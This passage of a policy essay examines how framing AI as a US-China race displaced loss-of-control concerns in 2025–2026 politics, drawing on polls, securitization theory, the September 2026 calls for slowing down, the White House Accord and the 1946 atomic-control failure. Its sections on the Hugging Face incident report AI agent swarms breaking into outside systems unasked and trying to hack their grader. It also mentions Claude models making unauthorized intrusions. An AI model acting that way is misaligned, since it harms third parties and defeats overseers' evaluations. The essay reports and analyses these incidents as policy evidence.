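
The change displaced concerns about bias and social harm more than concerns about loss of control. Britain dropped bias from its institute's work, and the Action Plan told American officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to AI risk. Those choices had more to do with domestic politics than with China.

### Who has to prove what

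In arguments about the AI race, people who want a test or a delay often have to show that it will not help China, whereas a company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that the drug is safe. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, praised Trump for revoking Biden's executive order, which he complained had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same." No unilateral rule can meet that standard, however little it burdens companies. Roussel and colleagues quote a similar claim from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China."

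The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it is on whether AI's contribution to AI research will compound. People who favor delay lose the argument if they have to prove that it will, and people who favor haste lose if they have to prove that they could keep control in that case. Deciding who must prove what can therefore settle the policy before anyone examines the evidence.

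In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen's firm paid for a website with a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The legislature passed it anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated reason was that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes.

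Those who wanted to remove rules also had to persuade Congress. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey report for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, count two failed attempts by Republican leaders to block state AI laws through must-pass bills.

### Secrecy and the evidence outsiders can see

Khlaaf and West point out that corporate secrecy hides how companies build their models, and military classification hides how the armed forces use them. Both leave fewer people able to check whether a system is safe or a claimed lead is real.

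Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment had this effect. In 2023 OpenAI likewise withheld GPT-4's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Both companies would have had a reason for secrecy even if all their competitors were American. Some secrecy also makes people safer, because publishing the weights of a dangerous model, or instructions for defeating its safeguards, would help anyone who wanted to misuse it.

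Events in the summer of 2026 were a counterexample. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists incidents in which agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' systems. The companies disclosed the incidents, and OpenAI published a report on its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that such disclosures can affect how people judge AI risk. The research firm tested arguments for AI safety rules on groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to the liberals but not to the conservatives. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants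 had never heard of, and participants stopped dismissing catastrophic risk as fearmongering. The groups were small and Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script, so the size of the effect is unknown. But if OpenAI had kept the incident secret, the August groups would have had only predictions to judge.

### Critics as helpers of the rival

Conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders over his panel with two Chinese scientists, accusing him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centers and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it," according to Transformer. In September Trump complained that "negative forces" were bringing up the dangers of AI, though he did not say they were working for China.

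Kelly may be right that China spreads such propaganda, but Sanders could still be right, because a true warning can also benefit a rival. The accusation moves the debate from AI to the speaker's loyalty or judgment, which opponents can attack without answering the warning.

The Cold War produced a much harsher case. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission included this advice in its charges against him. The following year it voted four to one to revoke his security clearance. The majority based its decision on his character and his associations with communists, not on his advice about the bomb, but other scientists had seen that dissent could put a security clearance at risk. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022, calling the process flawed.

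The charge is harder to use against a critic with a hawkish record. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is among the toughest members of Congress on China, and he also says that AI works against the working man. Toscano and Stone showed voters that statement without naming him, and 44% agreed with it.

### Whether race wording changes public opinion

If the race reading displaces safety concerns, people who hear about a race should become less willing to limit AI. The direct evidence is thin. The best-known American experiment, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told 2,000 Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some participants then read one of three short articles:

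- a call for heavy investment to stay ahead of China, quoting a National Security Council official
- a warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, quoting Musk
- the same warning with an appeal from the physicist Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of everyone

Participants then said how much they agreed with spending more on military AI, even if it made the arms race worse, and with cooperating with China, even if the United States lost some of its advantages. Only the Musk article made a clear difference, lowering agreement with military spending by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect. But all participants, including those who saw no article, had already read that a race was starting, so the experiment could not show the effect of the idea of a race by itself. Zhang and Dafoe also did not ask about regulating AI or slowing it down.

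America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports a poll of 2,000 registered voters that had no control group. The pollsters first asked whether voters preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or that "put limits on its development." They then told the voters that slowing down could let China and the Chinese Communist Party take the lead, and asked which danger was greater and whether they trusted the party to keep an agreement. Finally, they repeated the original question.

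A project linked to Newt Gingrich, the former Republican speaker of the House, polled voters on whether they preferred limits on AI or speed. After they heard only about the danger of falling behind, support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, and support for speed rose from 19% to 33%. Voters still preferred limits by 17 points. The shift fits the idea that race framing weakens support for caution, but some voters may have changed their answers because they guessed what the pollsters wanted.

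No American experiment since 2019 appears to have randomly varied wording about an AI race and then measured support for regulating or slowing AI. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a related experiment. Researchers reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of the technology conflict between the two countries, and this made them more willing to share their data. The result shows that reminders of a rivalry can make people accept less protection, although giving up privacy is not the same as accepting a more dangerous AI system.

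Opinion polls cannot show how race wording affects people's views, but they do show that people's answers depend on the alternative they are given. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least six out of ten, but RAND did not ask what they would give up for it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

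Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when an April 2026 survey made 2,702 voters choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. However, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents to a Politico poll in September split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. The samples and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but people may accept rules more easily than a slowdown because they expect rules to cause less delay.

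### Other reasons safety measures lose

Safety measures might fail for reasons unrelated to China, most obviously commercial pressure, with the race added later as a respectable argument. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months, mainly to reduce costs for companies and because technical standards were not ready. The Commission was not trying to beat China to superintelligence, although Europeans also worry about falling behind.

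Distrust of regulation explains a good deal of American policy. When Lutnick renamed the safety institute, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, so he saw security as an excuse for rules rather than a reason to drop them. Among the public, this distrust seems broad but weak. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that gave 1,202 adults the best arguments on both sides. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Yet 79% wanted AI systems that make important decisions about people's lives to pass a government test before use.

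Participants in the same survey read an argument from rivalry, that a ban on lethal autonomous weapons could give an advantage to enemies who ignored it. Majorities of 60% to 64% found the arguments against a treaty convincing, but 74% favored one, down from 81% the year before. People can find such an argument convincing and still give more weight to another consideration.

Doubt about the danger also reduces support for safety measures. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who thought AI was riskier were more likely to support regulation. A legislator who considers loss of control a fantasy has no safety concern for the race with China to displace. But doubt cannot explain the whole result of the Politico poll, in which respondents were divided about slowing down even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Fewer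 than four in ten rejected that possibility, so some people probably accepted the danger and still put staying ahead first.

One can test whether China is someone's real reason for opposing limits on AI, or only an excuse, by asking what they would do if China accepted the same limits. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. For them, the race was a real obstacle to regulation, but one that an agreement could remove. A lobbyist who would oppose a safety test even if China adopted it has some other objection, such as its cost.

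These explanations can also work together. A company may oppose a safety test because it is expensive, then persuade officials who mainly fear China to drop the test by citing the race. In that case, the test might have survived if the company had not opposed it or if the officials had been less worried about China.

### What security attention has paid for

Defenders of the security approach can reply that it has brought money and testing to AI risk. Legislators who would not fund research on AI escaping human control may pay to find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. AI companies also need the government's help with some of this work, because much of what officials know about nuclear weapons is classified. In 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, built a filter to detect dangerous conversations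 about nuclear weapons.

The renamed institutes have also produced useful results. CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The British institute's funding is weaker evidence for the security approach, because Britain committed the first £100 million in 2023, when ministers were still talking about safety.

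The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* argues that a lead over China would give officials time to regulate AI at home. But the Trump administration spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating it.

Security tests and loss-of-control tests overlap, because a model that can break into a network is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or it acts on its own. But most security tests measure what a model can do when told to. For example, British and American testers set Kimi K3 against a simulated corporate network to learn how far it could get in an attack. The test did not measure whether the model would start an attack unasked.

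## The September 2026 call to slow down and Washington's response

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked other organizations' computer systems without being asked to. By mid-September, the heads of several leading AI companies were saying that the industry should slow down. Most of the evidence that AI was speeding up its own development came from their own laboratories, so they knew it better than anyone in Washington, and they presented it as a reason for caution.

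This makes the episode the hardest test of the idea that race framing turns such evidence into an argument for moving faster. If the government had accepted the companies' reading, race framing would have less influence than it appears to. If it rejected that reading for reasons that had little to do with China, the race would not explain the outcome.

### The July letter

The companies' employees spoke first, in a joint statement published on July 28. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. The number of signatories grew from 1,171 to 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026).

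Many of the signatories were senior. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi lists OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety, and quotes Anthropic's announcement that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed. OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They wanted the ability to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not name China. Their referent object was society at large, and their request was modest enough to count as risk management.

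Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at the Capitol on July 29 that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and thought it was "in everyone's interest." The administration therefore knew about the companies' concerns more than six weeks before the public argument in September.

### The Hugging Face incident

The intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, alarmed the industry more than any other attack. In Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their assigned task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm also tried to break into the "grader," the system that evaluated its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

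Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, so this description calls for some caution. But he wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without authorization.

Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated. A single company can therefore pause without waiting for a treaty or a law, which became a point of dispute a few days later.

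Officials could judge the break-in more easily than a training curve. It was also a familiar kind of problem, since governments had been dealing with cyberattacks for decades. Officials could treat it as a computer security problem without accepting the larger claim that people were losing control of AI.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

On September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry.

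Amodei used the term more loosely than his company had in June, since no published figures showed an AI system designing its own successor without people. This made the danger sound closer, although the underlying claim that AI was speeding up AI research was well supported.

Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that agents become much more capable but remain as badly aligned as they were in the summer. He gave no calculation for the timeline, so the forecast is best read as an informed worry.

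He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
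3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. This step is ordinary regulation, but a shared limit on progress would be more unusual, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

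Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal, and he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

In the essay, Amodei sought to protect two referent objects, humanity and the democracies. He warned that refusing to build AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers," and promised that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the United States' lead. A reader who cared only about the American lead could agree with his warning about authoritarian governments and ignore the rest.

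Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, publicly agreed with him. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Such statements are easy to make. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and less than four months later he announced xAI. Still, the executives' support made it harder to dismiss the essay as one company's attempt to slow its competitors.

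### Trump's reply

President Trump responded on September 13, when a reporter at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins," as ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports. He also said "we can put guardrails," without naming any, and complained that people were "bringing up things that won't happen."

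The next day Trump made a live call to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. "It's a hoax," Trump said of the warnings. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president."

These remarks combine two easily confused arguments. The first, which Aschenbrenner made and Katzke and Futerman tried to answer, is that AI may be dangerous but losing to China would be worse. The second is that the danger does not exist. Someone who accepts the danger and races anyway has to compare two harms, and could change course if the risk of losing control rose or if China agreed to slow down too. But if haste adds no risk, as those who deny the danger believe, even a small gain from winning justifies it.

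Dismissing the warnings as a hoax is also an argument against slowing down that doesn't depend on the race. If the warnings are a hoax, the United States would have no reason to slow down even if China had no AI industry. The rivalry can still make the conclusion more persuasive, because "whoever wins AI wins" gives people a reason to hurry, which calling the warnings a hoax does not.

According to the same ABC News report, Trump also implicitly conceded that there are risks, suggesting that winning the race would itself help to address them. He did not estimate the risks or explain how an American lead would keep an American system under control.

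He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy." DuPont is a partial precedent. In 1986 the company, then the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, supported international limits on them, and two years later it promised to stop producing them. The chemicals were a small part of its business and it hoped to sell substitutes, so it was not risking bankruptcy. Its example shows that a company can ask for rules because a danger is real and also expect to do well under them. If the AI executives were inviting ruin, as Trump claimed, that would be evidence that they were sincere.

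### Sacks and Huang

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, attacked the companies' motives. He wrote that Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies would use the rules to hold back newer ones. On September 13 he added that he would support any company that chose to slow down because its unreleased models were frightening, but that it should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He also thought the companies feared lawsuits, since they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a seriously damaging cyberattack.

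Sacks and Trump agreed about what to do, but their reasons conflict. If Sacks is right that the companies have massive exposure to lawsuits, then their products might do massive harm, and the warnings can't be a hoax. Rules that bankrupted the leading companies also would not entrench them, though weaker rules might.

He is partly right about permission. A single company can slow down without it, as the pauses in training had just shown. But Anthropic had argued in June, according to Dawn, that a pause by one laboratory accomplishes much less than an agreement, because "it would change who the front-runner is." Companies might need permission for an agreement. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic jointly promised to delay their next models, they could face an antitrust case, and only the government can reliably remove that risk.

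Sacks had nevertheless identified a weakness in Anthropic's position, because the only one of the three steps in Amodei's essay that it took alone did not require it to slow down. Critics could also point to its finances. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Lawyers put severe warnings in a prospectus partly to protect the company from legal claims by future shareholders, so the warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes than it sounds.

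Huang, whose company might sell fewer chips in a slowdown, dismissed the risks as overblown. He was the most prominent industry leader on Trump's side of the argument.

### Congress

Congressional leaders were closer to the argument that accepts AI's dangers. On the same weekend as Trump's remarks in Ireland, House Speaker Mike Johnson called for "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away." But he did not want to "lose our edge in the global competition" with China, because he saw that as a national security threat. He did not say whether he would put safety measures or the lead over China first if they conflicted.

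He proposed "one big meeting" with the industry's leaders and called the issue a top priority, but said nobody needed to panic. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries criticized Republicans for letting members go home for the last part of September. Garekar found no firm plan and little will to regulate, although the midterm elections were less than seven weeks away and public opinion of AI was worsening. Congress had loose proposals but did not vote on a slowdown that month, so it is unclear from its response whether members would have rejected one because of China.

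### Xi's visit and the incident hotline

On September 25, Semafor contrasted Xi Jinping's public stance with Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is," under the headline *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). Xi had been asking for international rules for some time. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025, he promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization through which governments could coordinate.

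A country that would gain time from an American delay risks little by supporting rules in public. Xi's words do not show that he would have accepted inspectors in Chinese data centers, and they do not rule out the possibility that Vance raised in 2025, that China might keep going if the United States paused.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, according to a footnote in Amodei's November essay. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1963 when they opened a direct line between Washington and Moscow, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The line helped leaders avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, though it did not reduce either country's arsenal.

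An AI hotline could be useful for the same reason. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American hospital network without being told to, Beijing could explain that before Washington retaliated. But both governments could use the hotline and still develop AI as fast as possible, so it would fall far short of an agreement on pacing.

On October 2, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused wider cooperation despite the progress at the summit. If the main obstacle to a slowdown were the fear that China would not join, offering to work with China would be the obvious way to find out whether it would. Trump was willing to share warnings of accidents, but he did not want to pursue cooperation that could have removed his stated reason for racing.

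### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Between Xi's visit and that refusal, Trump got the industry meeting that Johnson had wanted. On September 29, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

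The text fits on one page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Companies that train and deploy the most capable models are to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
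- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The signatories wrote that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but that they would follow them regardless. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

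Some of this matches what Amodei wanted. The phrase about unintended hacking is plainly a response to the summer's incidents, and the word "alignment" brings loss of control into a document the president signed. But the outside auditor need not have the same access as an employee, and the reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, and there is no government penalty for ignoring them.

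The Accord depends on companies policing themselves, and that day's news gave reason to doubt that they would. Basu notes that, while Altman was speaking, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have caught this if its members had received the warnings and been willing to delay a product.

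Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start." Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Huang, seated beside the president, said that trust and innovation did not conflict and that "safety is how trust is earned." All three could sign or praise the Accord because it left open whether anyone should slow down.

### Whether the White House changed course

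Trump called the warnings a hoax on September 14 and signed a safety agreement 15 days later. The agreement looks much less like a reversal in light of earlier policy. On June 2 he had signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new models before release, as described in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). On August 4 officials met the leading companies to clear up confusion about how the government would treat their models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy because the rules that emerged were not public.

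The administration had therefore accepted voluntary checks before Amodei's essay, and it still preferred them afterward. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the Accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump also backed more data centers and vowed not to "stifle" the technology.

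Officials had been much tougher in June, when they took the unusual step of using export control law to keep Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market for a couple of weeks. Garekar attributes this to a fear that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Officials used no such power after agents attacked outside systems on their own, although those attacks were more direct evidence of lost control. A security bureaucracy built to deal with enemies may find it easier to act against the threat of a hostile person misusing a model than against agents acting on their own.

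On September 29 Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of a new era. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people. Once officials also use it for programs that sort mail or translate forms, warnings about superintelligence become harder to state, and a proposal to ban it can sound like a proposal to ban all AI. This confusion would follow even if Trump simply liked the grander name.

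On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Because Clayton oversees the spy agencies, his appointment brings AI closer to the security services, and Didier Bigo would expect it to stay there. The appointment does not show whether the group will worry more about Chinese models or about uncontrolled American ones.

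On balance, the White House changed its rhetoric more than its policy. The hotline and the outside audits are new, and they could matter if companies take them seriously. But in early October, as in August, no company had to slow down, and the president did not want any to.

### Amodei's November essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law, including speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He described its other voluntary actions as first steps toward following the proposed law before it existed, and hoped to formalize them over time.

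The November essay distinguishes more sharply between pacing and a pause. Amodei called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He also wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls," and he praised the White House for the hotline.

This could be an example of what Balzacq describes, a speaker fitting the message to a skeptical audience. But Anthropic had made the same case for export controls in 2025 and again in May 2026, so Amodei did not need to adopt new views to please Washington. More importantly, Amodei, the leading advocate of slowing down, accepted much of the race framing himself. He disagreed with Trump about whether the United States could keep its lead while moving more slowly, and about whether the danger was real.

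### Two moves and several audiences

In the theory's terms, Washington heard two rival claims about what was in danger:

| | The companies' move | Trump's move |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | Humanity, and the democracies' position | The American lead in AI |
| Threat | AI that improves faster than people can control it | China overtaking the United States |
| Main audiences | The White House, Congress, rival companies | Voters, Congress, the industry |
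| Measures sought | Embedded evaluators, limits on pace, talks with China | No slowdown, more data centers |
| Measures obtained | Voluntary audits, an incident hotline | No binding limits |

Neither move fits the standard account of securitization very well, because Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde were thinking of leaders who invoke survival to justify drastic action. The companies described a threat of catastrophe for everyone, which is macrosecuritization, but their first remedy resembled bank supervision. Trump described a national contest that would decide everything, but he used it to justify doing less. He asked for no emergency power in September and mainly wanted the government to leave the companies alone.

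If Hansen and Nissenbaum are right that calling an issue technical gives experts authority, the companies should have had an advantage, because they had the data and had suffered the incidents. But they also had an enormous commercial interest, and Trump and Sacks attacked them for it without examining the data. An independent scientific body with the same figures might have been harder to dismiss.

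The race with China explains Johnson's response better than Trump's. It was a real constraint for Johnson, who accepted that AI might escape human control but weighed that risk against the American lead. For Trump it was one argument among several. He would probably have refused anyway, because he disliked regulation, believed the danger was imaginary and distrusted Amodei, whom Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman." His rejection of safety work with China supports this reading, though he might also have thought that China would cheat. The episode shows that officials kept treating AI as a race after the people with the best evidence directly challenged that view, but not that this was their only reason for rejecting the call to slow down.

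### The public as a separate audience

Most Americans were closer to the companies than to the president on how fast AI should develop. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast," so Trump had not persuaded most Republicans that the pace was right. In Balzacq's terms, the companies had considerable moral support but could not get formal support from the officials who make binding decisions.

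The poll does not show that Amodei persuaded people. Other polls in 2026 had found the same unease, and people had many reasons for it besides loss of control. The Associated Press's September report mentions complaints about data centers' effects on farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. That month, Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI with plans to address safety, child protection and job losses. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of any of these.

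AP-NORC's question about speed also did not mention falling behind China, so the answers don't show what people would give up for a slower pace. When Politico's September poll raised that possibility, respondents were divided over whether slowing down was acceptable. Most voters already believed that AI was developing quickly, but the companies still had to convince them that the United States could slow down without losing too much ground to China. Many voters were still receptive to Trump's argument on that question.

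## Using security arguments to slow AI down, or taking AI out of security politics

In June, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with a single letter, but the September campaign for a slowdown produced no binding limit on any company. People who want AI to slow down can conclude that they should adopt the language of security because it gets results, or that they should avoid it because officials who gain emergency powers may use them for something else.

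People who want to slow AI down can use security arguments to do so, either by presenting AI as a threat to humanity or by arguing that America's own security calls for restraint. Others avoid security arguments because they want to leave AI to ordinary legislation, courts and auditors.

### Securitization on behalf of humanity

Earlier work on securitization dealt mostly with threats to states and nations. In *Macrosecuritisation and Security Constellations* (2009), Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritization for broader security claims that tie many local disputes together. During the Cold War, for example, governments treated a civil war in Angola as part of a worldwide struggle. Macrosecuritization is harder to achieve than ordinary securitization because the audience includes governments that distrust each other, and no parliament can authorize measures for all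 of them.

Macrosecuritization does not always favor restraint. Buzan and Wæver distinguished claims about physical dangers to everyone, such as nuclear war, from claims to defend a way of life that supposedly suits everyone. Both sides in the Cold War made the second kind of claim, and so did Leopold Aschenbrenner when he described China as a threat to the free world.

The political scientist Nathan Sears concentrated on physical dangers. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy centered on the survival of humanity, covering threats of human origin that could cause the collapse of civilization or worse. *Nathan Sears*, an account of his work, lists artificial general intelligence among these threats, along with nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and climate change. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, points out that Sears used securitization theory to define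 "security", a term other writers on existential risk had left vague.

Governments rarely treat such threats as emergencies. In his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), Sears later argued that attempts to make them do so often fail because great powers put national security first. Leaders may agree that a technology endangers everyone and still want it, because they fear what a rival would do with it. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, describes a similar pattern in nuclear politics, where arguments for deterrence drew on great-power rivalry, which obscured the case for protecting humanity. Pursuing national security this way undermines it, since no nation would survive the collapse of civilization.

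*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that every attempt so far to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find the existing explanations unconvincing, partly because scholars have neglected failed cases, so Sears's account is not settled. Governments have still achieved a good deal without full macrosecuritization, including a ban on most nuclear tests in 1963 and a 1968 agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

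### The failure of atomic control in 1946

The earliest attempt to control nuclear weapons shows how national security concerns can defeat a plan that all sides call necessary for humanity. In March 1946, an American committee with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from building bombs, because peaceful and military programs used the same materials and many of the same plants. It proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself.

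Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June and told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead." His revision added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the authority was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then arrange controls, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its program while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

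In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Sears's explanation fits this case well, because each government judged the plans by how they would affect its position against the other. But Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945 and might have rejected any inspections, so it is hard to know whether a better American offer would have succeeded.

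An agreement on AI would raise the same question of who goes first. Washington would want inspectors in Chinese data centers before it gave up any of its lead, and Beijing might want relief from chip controls before it let inspectors in. One advantage of pacing over disarmament is that the leader could keep the models it already has.

### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He wanted nations to unite behind the principle that people must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 chairmanship of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact."

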